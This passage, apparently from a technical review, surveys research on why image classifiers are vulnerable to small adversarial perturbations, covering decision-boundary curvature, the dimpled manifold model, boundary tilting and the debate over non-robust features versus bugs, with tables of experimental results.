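This was a single demonstration, and Fawzi and colleagues noted that it departs from their theory because the subspace was not random. They suggested that the law still holds approximately when a subspace has similar statistics to a random one. The demonstration still shows that small perturbations need not look like random noise.

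### Later tests of the flat-boundary assumption

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD inside random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and recorded the share of attacks that succeeded at each size limit ε. With an L2 limit, the success curves for different subspace dimensions m almost coincided when plotted against ε√(m/d), where d is the input dimension. An attacker with a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs twice the norm for the same success rate. With an L∞ limit, the corresponding quantity was ε·m/d. Both scalings can be derived for a linear classifier, and the agreement on a ResNet-50 extends the 2016 result to a deeper network and to whole success curves.

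The factor also fits attacks that change few pixels. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000. For a random subspace of that size, √(d/m) is only about 9.5.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two trained networks. They computed it in every direction at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. In both networks, the boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in a few, and many of the curved directions were the same from picture to picture. The architecture alone does not guarantee this flatness. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in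 *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that the boundaries of deep networks with random weights can become exponentially more curved with depth.

For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found up to 50 short adversarial perturbations, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a perturbation of norm 0.5 along any of the first ten directions changed the label of every picture. Even at a norm of 0.25, a perturbation along the tenth direction reduced accuracy to about 10%.

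Flat boundaries could not produce this result. A direction parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, and a CIFAR-10 picture has only nine rival classes, so flat boundaries would supply at most nine of these attack directions. The boundary must bend towards the picture in many of them. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found it larger in adversarial directions than in random ones. They also found that adversarial training flattened the boundary, but less so in random directions. The flat approximation is therefore most accurate in random directions, where the √d law needs it.

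The approximation also gets worse for some kinds of attack. Reza and colleagues (2023) report in *CGBA* that a flat boundary is a good model when the attacker will accept any wrong answer, but a poor one where curvature is high, as it can be when the attacker wants a particular class. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature along attacks aimed at a particular class and found it lower in adversarially trained and noise-trained classifiers than in ordinary ones. The ImageNet estimates came from points at distances of 30 to 80 from the picture, so they describe the boundary much further out than a minimal perturbation reaches.

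### Transformers and larger pictures

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others, are just as easy to attack. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reduced every transformer it tested to 0% accuracy with the two strongest of its six attacks, all within L∞ limits.

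However, transformers may be less linear close to a picture. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) moved ImageNet pictures in small steps along the gradient-sign direction and followed the features in the network's second-to-last layer. In two convolutional networks, the features moved along a nearly straight path. In two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, they turned sharply in the first few steps for some pictures and then went straight. When Kim and colleagues added random noise of about 13 grey levels before recomputing the gradient, they found that Swin-T's boundary was much closer than it had appeared from the original gradient.

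A curved path of features does not imply a curved boundary, so this does not directly test the √d law. But it does affect how to measure the gap between computed and random perturbations. An attack that uses only the gradient at the original picture can greatly overestimate ‖r*‖ for a transformer, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The law also doesn't determine how ‖r*‖ changes with the size of the picture. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. To fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of one set of pictures, they needed a root-mean-square change of up to 4 grey levels at 64 by 64 pixels and 1.7 at 400 by 400. In L2 terms the perturbation grew from about 1.7 to 4.6, much more slowly than √d. They doubted that high-dimensional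 geometry alone explains this, because the theorems that derive adversarial examples from it assume that each class is spread widely through image space. In their data each class took up a tiny share of the space, and that share shrank as resolution rose.

### What the law leaves unexplained

The √d law explains why random noise is harmless at sizes where attacks succeed, but not why the attacks look like noise. The derivation holds no matter what the direction u looks like. If the weights of a linear classifier formed a clear drawing of a ship, the minimal perturbation would be a faint ship, and random noise would still have to be √d times as long to change the classification.

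The attack direction also appears to be far from random. In their 2017 paper, Fawzi and colleagues found the 200 directions in which the boundary curved most across many CIFAR-10 pictures. These make up 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, so random noise has about 6.5% of its squared length in them. Adversarial perturbations had 41% for one network and 36% for the other. The most curved of these directions looked like small patches of stripes, similar to the edge detectors that image networks often learn.

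## Perturbations that leave the region of natural images

Geometry may still help explain why perturbations look like noise. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (first published in 2021 and later revised), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel ask why a change that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole does not look green and mushy. They answer that the change moves the picture out of the region where natural images lie, roughly at a right angle to that region, rather than towards real pictures of guacamole.

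### The dimpled manifold model

Almost any list of 3,072 random pixel values looks like static. Natural images are far more constrained (neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, for example), so they lie near the image manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance among CIFAR-10 images.

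Shamir and colleagues picture the manifold of natural images as a flat sheet halfway up a box, with red points for images of one class and blue points for the other. When they trained a network on red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard, the decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet instead of standing upright between the clusters. Shallow dimples took it just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. The shortest path from a red point to the boundary was therefore a tiny step straight down, even though the nearest blue cluster was far away across the sheet.

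Training only constrains the network's answers on the sheet, so the boundary can take any shape elsewhere. According to Shamir and colleagues, training first pulls a randomly placed boundary close to the sheet and then forms the dimples. If the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, shallow dimples can separate neighbouring points of opposite classes. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. But the distance was already small at the start, so this is weaker evidence than the three-dimensional demonstration.

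In this model, the perturbation looks like static rather than guacamole because it is perpendicular to the direction from the cat to the nearest picture of guacamole. Suppose the first axis points in that direction. A random direction perpendicular to it has a zero in the first coordinate and small positive or negative values, of about 1/√d, in all the others, so it contains nothing of the guacamole picture.

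### How perpendicular the perturbations are

To test whether perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold, Shamir and colleagues split each perturbation r into a part along the manifold, r_on, and a part perpendicular to it. They computed R = ‖r‖/‖r_on‖, which is 1 for a perturbation within the manifold and grows as the perturbation approaches a right angle to it. Random vectors also have large ratios, about √(d/k) for a k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space, by the same reasoning as for random subspaces.

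The paper's first experiments used synthetic images with an exactly known manifold. Each image's class depended on whether the average of 128 random numbers was below 0.5, and those numbers were expanded into its 3,072 pixel values. A random vector would have an R of 4.9. With a linear expansion, the attack had an R of 1.0, so it stayed within the manifold. Adding trigonometric functions or polynomials bent the manifold and raised R to 32.8 and 18.1, respectively. These attacks were within about two and three degrees of perpendicular to the manifold, compared with about twelve for a random vector, so the gradient pointed away from the manifold much more than chance would predict. The revised paper replaces these experiments with demonstrations in two and three dimensions.

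The manifold of natural images is unknown, so they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into k numbers and then rebuilds it. For PGD attacks, they measured R and the share of the effect on the class scores that came from r_on. They also ran attacks confined to the manifold and compared the distance these needed with the distance an unrestricted attack needed. The table compares their results with what a linear classifier would give at the same R.

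| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimension k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| R of a random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| R of the attack | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of effect from r_on, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Share of effect from r_on, linear classifier (1/R²) | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Relative distance within the manifold, measured | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Relative distance within the manifold, linear classifier (R) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

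On natural images, the attacks' ratios are close to those of random vectors. Only the CIFAR-10 attack leaves the manifold more steeply than a random vector does, and the difference is slight. On MNIST, about 7% of the attack's squared length lies along the manifold, compared with 2% for a random vector.

A linear classifier would also show the small effect of r_on that Shamir and colleagues took as evidence that the networks respond mainly to the perpendicular part of the perturbation. If the classifier's gradient is g and r points along g, the whole perturbation changes the score by ‖g‖‖r‖, while r_on changes it by ‖g‖‖r_on‖²/‖r‖. So r_on accounts for ‖r_on‖²/‖r‖² of the change, or 1/R², where R = ‖r‖/‖r_on‖. An attacker confined to the manifold can use only the part of the gradient along it, which is 1/R of the full length, and so must go R times as far to change the score by the same amount.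 These calculations are not in the paper, but they use only its published ratios and come close to all six measurements.

The extra distance within the manifold and the small effect of r_on therefore add little to what R already shows, and R is about the value a random direction would give. The natural-image results show that the gradient is about as unaligned with the manifold as noise is, not that it is strongly biased toward directions off the manifold.

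Even this conclusion depends on a rough approximation of the manifold. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 picture and its rebuilt version, about 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack. On ImageNet, the distance was 38.8, about 260 times the attack's length. The mean squared errors they list would imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still longer than the attacks. They measured the manifold's direction at the rebuilt picture and assumed it was the same at the original. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they also trained each autoencoder on only two classes.

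### Leaving the manifold and looking like noise

Attacks confined to the manifold changed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in ways people could interpret. One added a loop to the top of a 7 so that it looked like a 9, and another recoloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings so that it looked like a bird. Attacks confined to perpendicular directions produced faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, the changes were too small to see even when the attack stayed on the manifold.

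Some of this contrast may come from the autoencoder. Its manifold consists of picture-like changes, so even random noise might look less like static after projection onto it. Shamir and colleagues do not show projected random noise as a control. But projected noise probably would not add the particular loop that turns a 7 into a 9, so the autoencoder alone is unlikely to explain why the perturbations match the target class.

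A perturbation can be perpendicular to the manifold without looking like static. With k = 128 on CIFAR-10, there are 2,944 perpendicular dimensions, and they can contain stripes, blobs or other regular patterns as well as noise. The guacamole argument assumes that the attack is a random choice among these directions, but being perpendicular does not imply being random.

In an appendix, Shamir and colleagues write that L2 perturbations look much less random than L∞ ones, because their largest changes fall on the object and around its edges. In L∞ attacks, faint changes in the background become as strong as those on the object, so static covers the whole picture. Much of the uniform static in well-known adversarial examples may therefore come from the choice of norm.

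### Tilting the boundary

Five years earlier, Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had also proposed that the boundary lies close to the manifold. They developed the idea for linear classifiers, starting with one that assigns each picture to whichever of two classes has the nearer average image. This classifier's weights are the difference between the two averages, so its minimal perturbation looks like a faint mixture of the classes.

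Adding to the weights a pattern z that hardly varies across the data tilts the boundary. If the data do not vary along z at all, the tilt leaves every answer unchanged but brings the boundary closer to every picture. In one example, the variance along z is a millionth of the variance in the direction that separates the classes, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. If we ignore the tiny variation along z, the tilt also reduces the distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. About 98% of the squared length of the minimal perturbation then lies along z, so the perturbation looks like z.

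This can explain why the perturbations look like static better than a right angle alone. Natural images contain relatively little fine-grained detail, which is why compression can remove much of it. If the boundary tilts towards fine-grained patterns, the minimal perturbation will be fine-grained too. Tanay and Griffin judged the perturbation that fools GoogLeNet to be of this kind. But they disagreed with Goodfellow and colleagues about the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. Both groups judged by eye, and Tanay and Griffin thought the classifier's weights could be interpreted because they resemble the average 3 minus the average 7.

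Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers with different penalties on large weights. A strong penalty kept the weights close to the difference between the class averages, while a weak one let the decision boundary tilt and the classifier overfit the training data. Earlier MNIST measurements by Szegedy and colleagues fit this pattern. With a stronger penalty, fooling a linear classifier took larger changes, but the classifier also made more errors on clean digits.

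The dimpled manifold model extends Tanay and Griffin's idea of a tilted boundary to curved boundaries, and gives a different reason why these lie close to the data. Shamir and colleagues write that their two-dimensional experiment shows the same tilt when they zoom in between two data points. Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, but in the dimpled manifold model they also arise because shallow dimples are easier to learn.

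### Tests where the manifold is known

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided approximating the manifold by generating 60 by 60 drawings of curves from a known formula. The task was to decide whether each curve crossed itself. Changing the numbers that specified a curve always produced another valid drawing, so the researchers could attack those numbers and then recompute the correct answer. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

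Attacking the numbers that define the curve reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, even at the most effective of nine attack sizes, whereas a pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15 reduced it to 12.86%. This is stronger evidence that ordinary attacks depend on leaving the manifold than the autoencoder experiments provide, because the attacker could search the true manifold and found few errors. It does not show that the gradient points away from the manifold more than a random vector does, because almost any change to the pixels produces an image that is not a valid drawing.

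Shamir and colleagues argue that noise training should deepen the dimples, because random noise is also mostly perpendicular to the manifold. Kindermans and Staats tested noise training on their drawings with σ = 0.08, and accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. When they doubled the width and height of the pictures and kept the attack's average change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%. They note that noise training had been less effective in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

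After noise training, the perturbations were concentrated on a meaningful part of the curve. But when Kindermans and Staats split them into two parts, most of the effect came from the part that left the manifold of natural images.

### Measurements from 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random static and followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence. They did this many times and estimated the region's dimension from how widely the resulting images spread in each direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method gave at least 500 for the region and about 20 for the natural images.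 Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

This fits the dimpled model, in which a network classifies a vast number of images as cats even though they look nothing like cats. The estimate of 3,060 is less surprising than it appears, because an image inside such a region can change slightly in any direction without leaving it. The same is true of the set of pictures that people would call cats, because people ignore faint static. Natural photographs of cats are only a small part of that set.

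The link between dimension and robustness may partly reflect how much the sampling method had to change each image. If a network needs only a small change to static to classify it as a cat, the final images keep nearly all the spread of the static. A more robust network needs larger changes, which can reduce the spread. Salvatore and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found about as many dimensions for a string of gibberish as for a meaningful description.

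They also calculated how close a random point would be to an ellipsoid of a given dimension. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The smaller figure is still a distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation of norm 0.25 can fool an ordinary network on most pictures. The distance does shrink as the dimension grows, but not enough to explain how short adversarial perturbations are.

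Paiton and colleagues measured up to 50 adversarial directions around each CIFAR-10 picture, and their results partly support the dimpled model. The distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly as they added directions, including in mixtures of those directions. This fits a boundary that stays close to the data over a broad region. But flat boundaries could not produce so many short adversarial directions, so the boundary must bend around the picture in more ways than a gently dimpled sheet does. Paiton and colleagues did not measure the angle between these directions and the image manifold.

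### What fills the perpendicular directions

Melamed and colleagues offer a reason why the perpendicular part of a perturbation might really be random. They studied two-layer networks trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a unit's incoming weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. Since every input lies in the subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps the random values it had before training.

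These leftover weights still affect the network's response when a picture leaves the subspace. Suppose ℓ of the d dimensions are perpendicular to the data and k of the network's m hidden units are active for a given picture. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are perpendicular, this is about 0.5. Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation by adding and subtracting the leftover weights. Because these weights are random, the perturbation would look like static. The same pattern works on many pictures, with changes only to its sign and strength.

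If images lie in a flat subspace, training doesn't change the weights perpendicular to it. A perturbation in those directions looks like noise because it follows the random values the weights started with. Starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, made the networks more robust to it. The proof that a small perturbation changes the network's answer requires many more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units, so at CIFAR-10's size it covers networks with only about eight hidden units. Real images also vary slightly outside any flat subspace, so training does change those weights somewhat.

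Randomness left over from a network's initial weights cannot be the whole explanation. Two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftover randomness, yet in the 2013 and 2014 experiments, perturbations computed for one network often fooled another. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer as the main open problem for their model.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that two-layer networks are easier to attack off the data manifold when the surrounding space has more dimensions than the data by a wider margin, though their accuracy on ordinary data is unaffected. Removing the dimensions that the data doesn't use should therefore help, but Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that this has not made networks robust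 in practice.

Their explanation is that directions in which the data vary little can still carry information about the class. In their example, a network learns to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak distinguishes these too, but it varies much less. Gradient descent learns quickly from wing length and slowly from the beak, so the network can classify every example correctly while its decision boundary is still too close to many of them. They proved this difference in learning speed for simple linear models. In experiments, they report large gains in robustness from much longer training and from methods that correct for the difference in speed. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside a network, reduced these gains.

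This account is easier to reconcile with the transfer of perturbations between networks. The weakly varying features of a set of images are the same for every network trained on it, whatever the network's starting weights, so perturbations along those features could fool several networks at once.

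## Class information inside perturbations that look like noise

If perturbations follow weak patterns in the data, as Haldar and colleagues proposed, those patterns should also help classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training networks on images in which only the perturbation matched the label.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

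They began with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. For each training image, they chose a class and used PGD to push the network's answer towards it. The L2 limit was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds. Both limits amount to an average change of about two grey levels. They then labelled each image with its chosen class, so a horse perturbed towards "ship" still looked like a horse but was labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

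In one version they picked the new class at random for each image. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so the new class for every horse image was ship. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

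Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the dataset's 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. But neither way of relabelling would bias a network towards that answer.

Random noise in place of the perturbations could not produce these results. With random labels, neither the object nor the noise would contain information about the label, so the network could only memorise its training images and would score about 10% on new ones. With next-class labels, it would learn to label horses as ships and get almost every test image wrong.

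A fixed pattern of static for each class would fail too. A network could easily learn that one pattern goes with "ship", but this wouldn't help on the test images because real photographs of ships don't contain the pattern. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses* to conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class. Such patterns cannot come from the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues described.

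Ilyas and colleagues ran a control that comes close to the case of random noise. They computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose answers usually stay the same under changes of this size. New networks trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images scored 25.2% when the labels were random classes and 5.8% when each label was the next class. The network trained on next-class labels gave the next class for 65.5% of test images, so it had learned from the visible objects. When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, the new network gave the next class for only 16.2% of test images and the correct class for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects.

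They also trained five kinds of network on the next-class images. The kinds that learned most from the ResNet-50's perturbations were also fooled by them most often. This suggests that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same features.

In a further experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. An ordinary network trained on the adjusted images scored 85.4% on clean test images and 21.85% under L2 attacks of norm 0.5. A network trained the same way on the original images scored 0% under those attacks, so some of the weakness to attack comes from the data.

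### Why a useful feature can be easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so its sign tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who perturbs each image within the limit can make that average negative. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not an attacker can reverse it.

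They show how such features arise with an example of two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The clouds have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the features vary independently, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. A feature that hardly varies within a class can therefore get a large weight even if its mean differs little between the classes.

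Suppose one feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature separates the classes better, because its means are two standard deviations from zero and the first feature's are only one. A linear classifier that gives the features weights of 1 and 40 is right 98.7% of the time. But the centre of each class is only 0.125 from the boundary, and the shortest path there changes almost only the second feature. If the classifier used only the first feature, each centre would be 1 from the boundary, but accuracy would fall to 84%.

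The clouds of data points are wide along the first feature and narrow along the second. A change of 0.1 has the same L2 norm along either feature, but along the second it is two standard deviations, so it changes the classifier's score far more.

For a slightly relaxed version of this problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved what L2 adversarial training does when the limit is small enough. The classifier keeps the correct means but replaces Σ with

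½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. The main effect is to add variance in the narrow directions, which lowers their weights. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example above, the two weights become nearly equal, the distance to the boundary rises to about 0.77, and accuracy falls to about 86%. The classifier's gradient also turns towards the line between the class means, in keeping with the more recognisable gradients of adversarially trained networks.

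The Gaussian example does not show what non-robust features look like in photographs. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for them by splitting CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks into linear patterns, from coarse to fine. Against L2 attacks, the fine patterns were less robust than the coarse ones but also less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and fragile. Adding many weak, fragile patterns together, each with the sign that agreed with the labels, produced a feature that was both. A sum of many fine patterns would probably look like static to a person, though Goh did not test this.

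Goh also found a flaw in the definition. It counts a mixture of a robust, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one as a useful, non-robust feature, even though an attacker needs to change only the useless part. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is such a mixture. But the next-class experiment shows that these mixtures cannot be the whole explanation. If the perturbations changed only useless patterns, the new network would have learned to connect the visible objects with the wrong labels and failed on the test images.

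### Objections to the relabelling experiments

The random-class experiment has a weakness that the next-class experiment avoids. Because the visible objects don't predict the random labels, a network could learn from even a slight strengthening of a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features that provably resist L2 changes of 0.25. A linear classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-class images. Goh compared this with 88%, which is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The matching CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so robust features may account for more of the result than the comparison suggests. Nonlinear robust features might account for even more.

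The same kind of classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, after training on the next-class images. Robust features point to the wrong class in that experiment, so they cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher accuracy in the other experiment.

Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, but those features would help on ordinary test images only if they were useful for classifying them, which is what the experiment was meant to show.

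### Perturbations that other networks ignore

PGD moves an image towards the target class along the gradient, so it may add real features of that class. For example, it may make a picture of a dog bluer when the target is "plane". Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered the attack to prevent this. Each step lowered the attacked network's loss on the target class plus the average loss of ten other networks on the correct class. The perturbation therefore had to fool one network while the other ten still classified the image correctly.

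Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 2.5. The last two columns of the table show how often a network trained on the perturbed images classified unaltered test images as the correct class or the next class.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Correct class after relabelling | Next class after relabelling |
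|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's version | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network that was not among the ten used in the attack. A network trained on the perturbed images learned from the visible objects, as it would have with random noise. Fooling one network therefore doesn't prove that a perturbation contains useful features.

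The experiment does not show how common such perturbations are at the minimal length, because it allowed perturbations up to five times as long as the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. It also does not prove that the perturbations contain no class features. The attack also rewarded changes that made the ten other networks more confident in the correct class, so it may have added features of that class. A network trained on horse images that had extra horse features and the label "ship" would fail the test in the same way.

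Nakkiran also built a set of images in which the classes have no subtle differences. Every picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. But an attacker could change this network's answer on almost every test image by altering each pixel value by 0.01. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training data. It became fragile because it fitted the wrong labels, which forces a network to change its answer sharply near individual images.

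In reply, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They accept that some don't, and call these "bugs", but claim that removing the bugs would leave the useful, fragile features in place. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their earlier finding, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones a new network learned nothing from.

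They cited their own CIFAR-10 results as evidence that networks can learn more from the perturbation than from the object. Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD suggest that this depends on the attack. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the network trained on relabelled images gave the correct class for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%, so the visible object influenced it more than the perturbation did.

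### Measuring how many are bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to tell the two kinds apart one example at a time. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' class probabilities. They scored each example by how much this average changed between the original image and its adversarial version. A score of 1 means the average changed as much as it typically does between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the average hardly changed, which marks the example as a bug.

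The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under L∞ PGD. It counts successful attacks that scored below 0.1. It also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which optimises for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The second column gives the largest L2 norm each L∞ limit allows.

| L∞ limit | Largest L2 norm | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Scores below 0.1, ordinary training | Scores below 0.1, SAM |
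|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 0.65 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 1.09 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation limit counted as bugs, and almost none did at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues concluded that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than exploiting a useful feature, but that gradient attacks tend to exploit useful features when the limit is large enough.

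But the score partly reflects the size of the perturbation. A very small perturbation may push along a feature that all the networks share and still be too weak to change the copies' answers, as the MNIST transfer tests by Szegedy and colleagues suggested. Some of the bugs at 1/255 may therefore be weak perturbations along shared features, so the 64.3% should be treated as an upper estimate.

In another test, Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial images whose perturbations all had the same limit of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This is better evidence that two kinds exist, because the limit cannot explain the difference. The bugs also lay in sharper dips of the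 loss, which may be why SAM reduced their number. A rival explanation for directions that fool only one network is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

They also measured shared features in the L2 norm, by computing perturbations on the four copies and finding how large they had to be to fool the original network. The average norm was 0.38 with either ordinary training or SAM, and 1.61 with adversarial training. MadryLab's direct attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on most pictures with a norm of only 0.25. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the smallest perturbations work partly because of the peculiarities of one network.

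When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10, the new networks scored 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the next class. With perturbations from Nakkiran's attack, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They found less support for the attempt to remove non-robust features from the data. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, a network trained on the resulting data was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the attacks that succeeded on it also changed the predictions of its copies, so it had apparently learned non-robust features again.

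### Averaging away the static

If a perturbation combines a part that many networks share with a part specific to one network, averaging perturbations from many networks should bring out the shared part. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) tried this on 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) extended the work with more attacks and controls in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*.

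For each picture, the researchers made ten copies with faint Gaussian noise for each of 270 networks, computed a perturbation for every copy, and averaged all 2,700 perturbations. Averaging N perturbations preserves the part they share and reduces independent noise by a factor of √N. Perturbations from the same network have some of their noise in common, so the actual factor is probably between 16, the value for 270 independent perturbations, and 52, the value for 2,700.

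A single network's perturbation looked like static, but the average across networks showed the outline of the object in the original picture, such as a shark or a frog, with light and dark reversed. Adding this pattern to the picture lowers the object's contrast, which Menn and colleagues call masking. A linear classifier would give the same pattern for every picture, so the dependence on the picture must come from the networks' nonlinearity.

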